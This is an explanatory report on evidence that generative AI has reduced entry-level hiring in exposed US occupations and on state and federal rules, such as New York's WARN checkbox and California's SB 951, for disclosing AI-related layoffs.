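Critics point out that the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘It’s not going away’*, reports that Google economists were among those who blamed interest rates. SIEPR cites two papers which found that hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after the first rate increase but before ChatGPT's release. According to the title of a study that Simon herself co-wrote, AI-exposed jobs "deteriorated before ChatGPT".

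Brynjolfsson replied that the jobs most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, are among the least exposed to AI. When the economists controlled for this sensitivity, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, the same as without the control. But their measure of sensitivity is based on rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss much of interest rates' effect on software companies and other office employers.

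A better reply to the interest-rate explanation is that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked, and was concentrated in occupations where people used Claude to hand over whole tasks. Young workers' employment did not show the same decline in occupations where people mostly used Claude to help with their own work. Higher interest rates alone would not obviously produce that difference.

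The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* nevertheless accepts part of the objection. It reports that, with its broadest set of controls, the declines become statistically significant only in 2024, and that the earlier ones were probably not due to AI. An effect from 2024 onward is also more plausible because AI models could do much less office work in 2022.

The end of the technology hiring boom doesn't explain much of the gap. Leaving out computer occupations hardly changed the result, and leaving out technology companies reduced the relative decline only from 19 to 17 points. (These figures come from a slightly different sample of companies.) The pandemic boom did affect exposed jobs more generally. Young workers' employment in them, relative to the least exposed jobs, rose by about 13 points to a peak in mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. If the fall were only a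 correction, it should have stopped at around 13 points, which it had reached by late 2022.

Education is harder to rule out. Many exposed jobs require a degree, and controlling for the share of college graduates in each occupation cuts the decline from 18 points to 9. The pandemic may have left recent graduates less prepared for work, so that employers would have hired fewer of them even without AI. Or AI may be especially good at what people learn in college, in which case the control removes part of AI's effect. The payroll data can't distinguish between these explanations.

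Lichtenberg reported that the economist Torsten Slok blames a labor market in which companies hire and dismiss few people. This could hurt graduates more than others, because they often start their careers at 22 or later and so depend heavily on hiring at that age. But Slok's explanation doesn't easily account for the similar gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in jobs that don't require a degree.

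### Other data and other countries

Government surveys show a much smaller decline nationwide. In the ADP data, young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs fell 13 points behind their employment in the least exposed jobs between 2022 and 2024. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, the gap was only 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

The two sources show similar gaps in professional services, information and finance (23 and 21 points) and differ most in education, health care and public administration. The ADP figures therefore probably exaggerate the national decline, but they look more reliable for the office industries at the center of the AI-washing dispute.

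In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) looked for the same pattern in public data and in earlier downturns. They compared the change in young workers' employment in exposed industries with the change in other industries, then subtracted the corresponding difference for older workers. On this measure, young workers had fallen behind by about 16% by the end of 2025, compared with 15% and 18% around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09.

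Young people's job prospects in these industries can evidently worsen without generative AI. But the US decline after 2022 was unusually large for a period without a recession. The estimated size also depends on the method. In a household survey, it shrank from about 12% to 2% when the researchers gave every combination of occupation, state and month equal weight. They concluded that they could not attribute the decline to AI using their data.

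Researchers also disagree about whether remote work explains the fall in junior hiring in jobs exposed to AI. Lambert and Schindler found that it does, perhaps because new employees learn more slowly when their colleagues are at home. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis with payroll data, they found that AI exposure still predicted less junior hiring after they accounted for remote work. Both teams used almost the same method, so their different data probably explain most of the disagreement.

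Evidence from abroad is also mixed. Studies have found less hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI in Britain, according to SIEPR, and in France, according to Meng and Chen. The French study found that employers were also ending fewer young workers' contracts, much as in the United States. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same age pattern in Denmark, but it was no stronger at companies that encouraged employees to use AI, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports. If AI were the main cause, the pattern would probably be stronger at those companies.

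### Did companies that adopted AI hire fewer people?

Comparing companies that use AI with companies that don't should be a better test than comparing occupations by their exposure to AI. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) used online career profiles to follow more than 280,000 US companies. It counted a company as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 companies had done so.

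Junior employment followed similar trends at AI adopters and other companies from 2015 to 2022. It began to fall at the adopters in early 2023, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to the other companies. Senior employment had no similar change in trend. The adopters' junior employees had become less likely to leave, so the decline came from reduced hiring.

The decline began surprisingly soon after ChatGPT's release, since companies usually take longer to automate work. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that managers hired fewer juniors because they expected AI to do the work later, but the two researchers could not test this explanation directly. If they are right, the decline would be similar to layoffs made in anticipation of AI, and hiring could recover if managers overestimated what AI would be able to do.

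*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026), a study of 21,559 US companies, found that employment grew at the companies that spent the most on AI. Their entry-level staff also increased by 12% over two years, compared with similar companies that had not yet started paying for AI. Simon's own research therefore gives little support to the idea that the heaviest users of AI are hiring fewer people.

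Both studies used data from Revelio Labs, so the disagreement probably comes from which companies they counted as adopters. The heavy spenders had 27 employees on average, while Hosseini and Lichtinger's adopters were much larger than the other companies in their data. A startup may use AI to take on more customers, while a large bank may use it mainly to save money. Entry-level employment at the heavy spenders already differed noticeably from the comparison group's in two of the 11 months Kharazian and colleagues checked before adoption, so AI may not account for all the growth.

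Job advertisements don't show an overall decline either. SIEPR cites Federal Reserve research that found no evidence of AI adopters advertising fewer jobs, and says that postings for software developers had grown faster than others over the past year. But companies may be advertising for experienced developers while hiring fewer beginners, and total postings wouldn't show that change.

### What a hiring effect would mean for the accusation

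The evidence that AI has reduced hiring of young people is stronger than the evidence that it has caused many layoffs, although researchers disagree about how much of the decline AI explains. A Fortune article about AI-washing cited the Stanford study's 13% decline as evidence that AI was affecting jobs. But a decline caused by reduced hiring doesn't support a company's claim that AI caused its layoffs. Amazon's October 2025 cuts, for example, fell mostly on middle managers, while the Stanford study found no comparable decline among experienced workers.

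A company may hire fewer people because of AI but lay off staff for another reason. For example, a bank that used to hire 300 graduates a year to write reports might now hire only 50 because AI drafts them. In the same year, it might dismiss 400 branch employees because fewer customers visit. Blaming AI for those dismissals would be AI-washing, even though AI had eliminated 250 openings that the bank never mentioned. Critics could prove that AI didn't cause the dismissals, but that would not prove that nobody missed out on a job because of AI.

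The unannounced losses could be larger than the announced ones. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of employees in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's sample in November 2022, and about 57% of workers that age in the Stanford study were in the two most exposed groups. Employment in those groups grew 21 points less than in the others:

0.074 × 0.57 × 0.21 ≈ 0.9% of all employees

The AI-attributed cuts announced from 2023 to November 2026 come to about 0.14% of US employees. If AI caused a sixth of the hiring gap, it would have affected about as large a share of jobs as those cuts. This comparison is rough because the ADP companies have a larger share of jobs exposed to AI than the country as a whole, and because some of the young people they didn't hire will have found other work.

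AI may also have increased layoffs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2026 study of unemployment insurance claims in California that found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in jobs exposed to AI. Their own payroll data end in June, so they don't cover November, when employers attributed another 21,000 cuts to AI.

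## What companies must disclose about the causes of layoffs

US employers have to give notice of most large layoffs, but federal law doesn't require them to say whether AI was the reason. Listed companies must also explain costly layoffs to investors, but they can choose their own wording. New York began asking employers about automation in March 2025, and Connecticut and California have since passed their own laws.

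### Layoff notices and investor filings

The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act generally requires employers with 100 or more employees to give 60 days' notice before laying off at least 50 workers at one location, according to SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs* (2025). Employers must notify the workers or their union, as well as state and local officials. They must tell the state where and when the layoffs will happen, whether they are permanent, and how many people in each job title they will affect.

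The federal WARN Act does not require employers to give the reason for a layoff. An employer that gives less than 60 days' notice must briefly explain the delay, for example by describing a sudden loss of business, but that explanation only has to justify the short notice. California's older law did not require a reason either. A State Assembly analysis noted this year that employers did not specifically have to identify layoffs driven by AI.

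The job titles still help readers check a company's explanation. If a company blames AI for 80 layoffs but its notice lists 80 forklift drivers, a new chatbot is unlikely to be the cause.

Listed companies must also file a Form 8-K with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), usually within four business days, when they commit to a plan to dismiss employees and expect material costs from it. The company has to describe the plan and the circumstances that led to it, and estimate the costs and the completion date, as Pinterest did in its January filing. But it doesn't have to rank its reasons or show evidence for them, so it can meet the requirement to describe the circumstances by writing that it is "simplifying its structure".

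### When blaming AI could break securities law

A company's statements to investors still have to be true. Under the main federal rule against securities fraud, a statement about layoffs breaks the law if it is false or misleading, it is material, and the company knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true. A statement is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Shareholders who sue must also show that the falsehood cost them money.

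Suppose a software company with 5,000 employees dismisses 2,000 and tells investors that its AI now does their work. Contractors abroad actually do most of it, and the chief executive, who has seen their invoices, knows the statement is false. Investors would care because the contractors' bills use up much of the expected savings. The same lie about job cuts at a 20-person office would probably be too small to matter to them.

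Most explanations in the AI-washing debate would be harder to challenge. The head of the company that owns Indeed and Glassdoor wrote that "AI is changing the world", which is too vague to be false. A company that dismisses people because it expects AI to do their work is making a forecast. In shareholder lawsuits, federal law generally protects forecasts if the company attached meaningful warnings, or if the shareholders can't prove that executives knew the forecast was false. A company could also cite Mark Ma's finding that the average stock return after AI-related layoffs was close to zero, and argue that investors cared little about the explanation.

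The SEC has already acted against a company that overstated how much human work its AI replaced. In January 2025 it settled a case against Presto Automation, which sold restaurants a voice system for taking drive-through orders. Presto had claimed that the system eliminated the need for people to take orders, but the SEC found that people had to help with the vast majority of orders. The SEC brought the case under a provision that requires only negligence, so it did not have to prove that Presto meant to deceive anyone.

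The Presto case concerned a product, and there seems to be no case so far in which the SEC or a court has penalized a company for wrongly blaming layoffs on AI. David Shargel, a lawyer at Bracewell, said in a comment the firm republished in March that companies doing so face "serious repercussions" if regulators think they misled investors (Bracewell, 2026).

The outcome of such a case would probably depend on the company's internal records. Kelsey Szamet, the employment lawyer, told LeadDev that it "raises issues" if a company publicly blames AI while saying internally that it wants to cut costs. Szamet said courts may also examine the company's explanation if dismissed workers challenge the layoffs.

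### New York's unticked box

New York's WARN law is stricter than the federal one. It requires 90 days' notice and applies to private businesses with at least 50 full-time employees in the state, according to Gutstein and Uddin (2025) in *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*. Since March 2025, employers filing a notice have also had to tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Those who tick it must name the technology, according to the National Law Review.

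None of the more than 160 companies that filed notices in the first year ticked the box. They included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, according to HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026). On 3 December, Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026) again reported no notices citing AI "in the year since" the change. The box had existed for about 21 months by then, so the report doesn't rule out a case after the first year.

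Would honest answers have produced no ticks at all? That depends on how many of the companies had cut jobs partly because of AI. If each company had a 5% chance of having done so, the probability that none of 160 did is tiny:

0.95^160 ≈ 0.03%

At 1% it is much larger:

0.99^160 ≈ 20%

Employers attributed 4.7% of announced job cuts to AI in the first 11 months of 2025, but a few large companies can account for most of those cuts, so the share of companies citing AI may have been well below 5%. The empty boxes are some evidence of underreporting, but weaker evidence than they seem.

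A company may have good reasons to cite AI to investors but not on the form, since talking about AI can make it look modern to shareholders and ticking the box brings it no benefit. Sarah Rodehorst, who runs a human resources software company, told Bloomberg that explicitly attributing a layoff to AI carried "real reputational risk", according to Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025).

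The form is also an official filing. Littler's *Governor Hochul Seeks to Expand New York WARN Notice Requirements* notes that the governor's proposal for it gave no guidance on how employers should present the information. A lawyer who isn't sure whether AI "contributed" may prefer to leave the box blank. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance on what counts and whether an answer is mandatory.

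Both statements can also be true. A bank that closes a department to pay for AI can tell investors that AI led to the layoffs and still reasonably leave the box blank, because no machine took over the work. Amazon's blank box is consistent with what the company said in January, when it blamed layers of management.

The form doesn't cover small layoffs. The Montefiore hospital system, for example, eliminated 12 nursing jobs, too few to require a notice.

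### What the new laws and bills would collect

By early December 2026, two other states had passed laws on AI and layoff notices. New York's legislature had also passed a bill requiring regular reports that would not depend on a mass layoff, and Congress had a similar bill before it:

| Measure | Who reports | How often | What they report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York WARN form | Private employers with 50 or more full-time staff in the state | Before a large layoff | Whether automation contributed, and which technology | In use since March 2025 |
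| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Employers filing federal WARN notices | Before a large layoff | Whether the layoffs relate to AI or another technological change | In force since October 2026 |
| California SB 951 | Employers with 75 or more staff at a site | Before a large layoff or closure due substantially to AI or automation | Posts lost, functions to be automated, type of system | Signed in September 2026, not yet in force |
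| New York AI Labor Information Act | Listed companies and businesses with more than 50 staff | Every year | Workers displaced or hired, posts left unfilled, how the business uses AI | Passed in June 2026, unsigned in early September |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Federal agencies, listed companies and some private ones | Every quarter | Layoffs, unfilled posts, hiring and retraining due to AI | Before Congress |

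The laws differ in how large a part AI must play in a layoff before employers have to disclose it. Connecticut employers must disclose layoffs "related to" their use of AI, according to Proskauer's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Law*, and the National Law Review interprets this to include layoffs in which AI was a contributing factor. California's law covers layoffs that AI or other automation caused "in whole or in substantial part" by replacing or automating jobs, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026).

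Suppose a company cuts 60 jobs, 20 because software has taken over the work and 40 because it has lost customers. In Connecticut it would have to disclose the connection to AI. In California it would have to do so only if a third counts as "substantial", which the law doesn't define. The June version of the bill covered only layoffs caused "in whole" by AI or other automation, according to Thomson Reuters (2026). Under that version, the company could have reported nothing, as could almost any employer with a second reason for its cuts.

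California employers will have to list the job functions that AI "will" automate, so the law can cover job cuts made because employers expect AI to do the work later, as well as cuts where AI has already replaced workers. It doesn't seem to cover cuts made to pay for AI, where no system takes over the job.

Earlier drafts of the bill required an employer to notify the state when it stopped hiring for a job because of AI (CalMatters, *SB 951*, 2026). Lawmakers also dropped that rule, and the final law only requires a state report on the subject by January 2028. An insurer that does not replace clerks who leave will therefore have nothing to disclose, although lost hiring may be a larger effect of AI than layoffs.

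It isn't clear when California employers must start. Giella gives July 2027, but the signed text doesn't include that date, and most California laws take effect on the 1 January after the governor signs them.

The New York and federal bills would both cover unfilled positions. New York's AI Labor Information Act, set out in the State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026), would require a business to estimate how many previously filled positions it decided not to fill "due in full or in part" to AI. The first reports would be due on 1 March 2027, according to Thompson Coburn's *New York Legislature Passes AI Workforce Impact Disclosure Bill*. But lawmakers were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to act when *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026) was published on 4 September, and Giella's December overview doesn't list the act among the state's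 rules.

Even if Hochul signs it, the act would do little to settle arguments about particular companies, because the state would publish totals by industry, region and size of business. Outsiders could learn, for example, that New York's banks had displaced 3,000 people, but not whether a particular bank had told the state the same thing it told its shareholders.

Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the federal bill on 5 November 2025. Employers would report to the Department of Labor every quarter, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Unveil Bill Requiring AI Layoff Reporting*, and the department would compile a public report. The bill would cover listed companies and certain private ones, according to TechRadar's *New US Senate bill calls for agencies and companies to be forced*. It went to the Senate's health, education, labor and pensions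 committee, according to U.S. Congress' *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025). Three members of the House introduced a version in June 2026, but neither version had become law by December.

A quarterly federal count would cover hiring and retraining as well as layoffs, unlike the Challenger tally. But it would share the tally's main weakness, which is relying on employers' own accounts of why they cut jobs.

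### What employers object to

Employers' main objection is that nobody can separate AI from the other causes of a layoff. The Business Council of New York State, which represents more than 3,200 members, called the attempt "statistically speculative and operationally impossible" in its *S8706-B (Hinchey)/A9581-B (Bronson)*. State senator George Borrello asked whether it counts as a lost job if a business uses ChatGPT for its advertising instead of hiring someone, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026).

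The objection is partly right. A company that bought new software, lost a client and reorganized its offices in the same year can't say exactly how many of its 200 job cuts each of these caused. But an executive who tells investors that AI made the cuts possible faces the same difficulty. If a company knows enough to say that in public, it should be able to give the state a rough number and explain its method.

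The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 951 because of compliance costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The Business Council argued that New York's reports could expose trade secrets and that a federal law would soon replace them. The concern about trade secrets is more reasonable for New York's act, which requires businesses to describe in some detail how they use AI and with what safeguards, than for a notice that gives only the type of system.

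The penalties are small for a large company. New York could fine a business up to $500 a day for failing to report, or $182,500 a year, and would waive or reduce the fine if the business fixed the problem within 90 days. That gives a large employer little reason to spend much on an accurate estimate. The state may never contact an employer that reports zero.

Vague questions make it even easier for employers to avoid disclosing AI's role. An employer can decide that AI was not a "substantial" cause, or describe an AI system as ordinary software. According to BillTrack50, one New York bill would require WARN notices to give the estimated percentage of affected positions and describe the technology. A percentage would be more informative than a ticked box, but employers would still decide for themselves what caused the layoffs.

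### What a useful disclosure would contain

States could avoid much of this difficulty by asking for facts instead of causes. An employer may not know what share of a layoff AI caused, but it does know when it began using a system and which jobs it is cutting. Here are the answers that two invented insurers might give, after both tell investors that they are dismissing 100 claims clerks because of AI:

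| Question | First insurer | Second insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Which posts are you cutting? | 100 claims clerks in Albany | 100 claims clerks in Albany |
| Which tasks will AI do? | Check invoices and approve small claims | Check invoices and approve small claims |
| Which system? | An AI agent that reads documents | An AI agent that reads documents |
| When did it start handling real claims? | Eight months before the notice | Planned for next year |
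| What share of claims did it settle last month? | 55% | 0% |
| Who will do the remaining work? | The other 100 clerks | A contractor in Manila |

The first insurer's answers are consistent with layoffs in which AI replaces the workers. The second insurer may sincerely expect AI to do the work, but for now people abroad will do it, which is similar to what Australian unions complained about at Qantas.

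California's law covers only the first three questions, and the two insurers gave identical answers to those. The law's most important omission is the date the system was deployed, because a system that isn't running yet can't have replaced anyone. The date is also easy to check against a contract or the system's records, and disclosing it reveals very little to competitors.

Naming the supplier and product would also help, and might have shown whether Montefiore's software used AI. An earlier version of SB 951 would have required employers that stopped hiring because of AI to identify the system's developer or seller, explain its purpose and list any new jobs it created, according to the California Legislature.

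Every employer filing a layoff notice should have to answer questions about AI, even if it says AI played no part. Under California's law, a company that considers AI a minor cause can file an ordinary notice without explaining how it reached that view. If the company had to list the AI systems used in the affected departments and when each came into use, it would have to make a false statement of fact to hide that AI had replaced workers, rather than just give a convenient opinion about causes.

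A second report a year later would show whether the employer had refilled the jobs and who was doing the work. A notice filed before the layoffs would have made Commonwealth Bank of Australia's claim look sound, because its voice bot was already in use.
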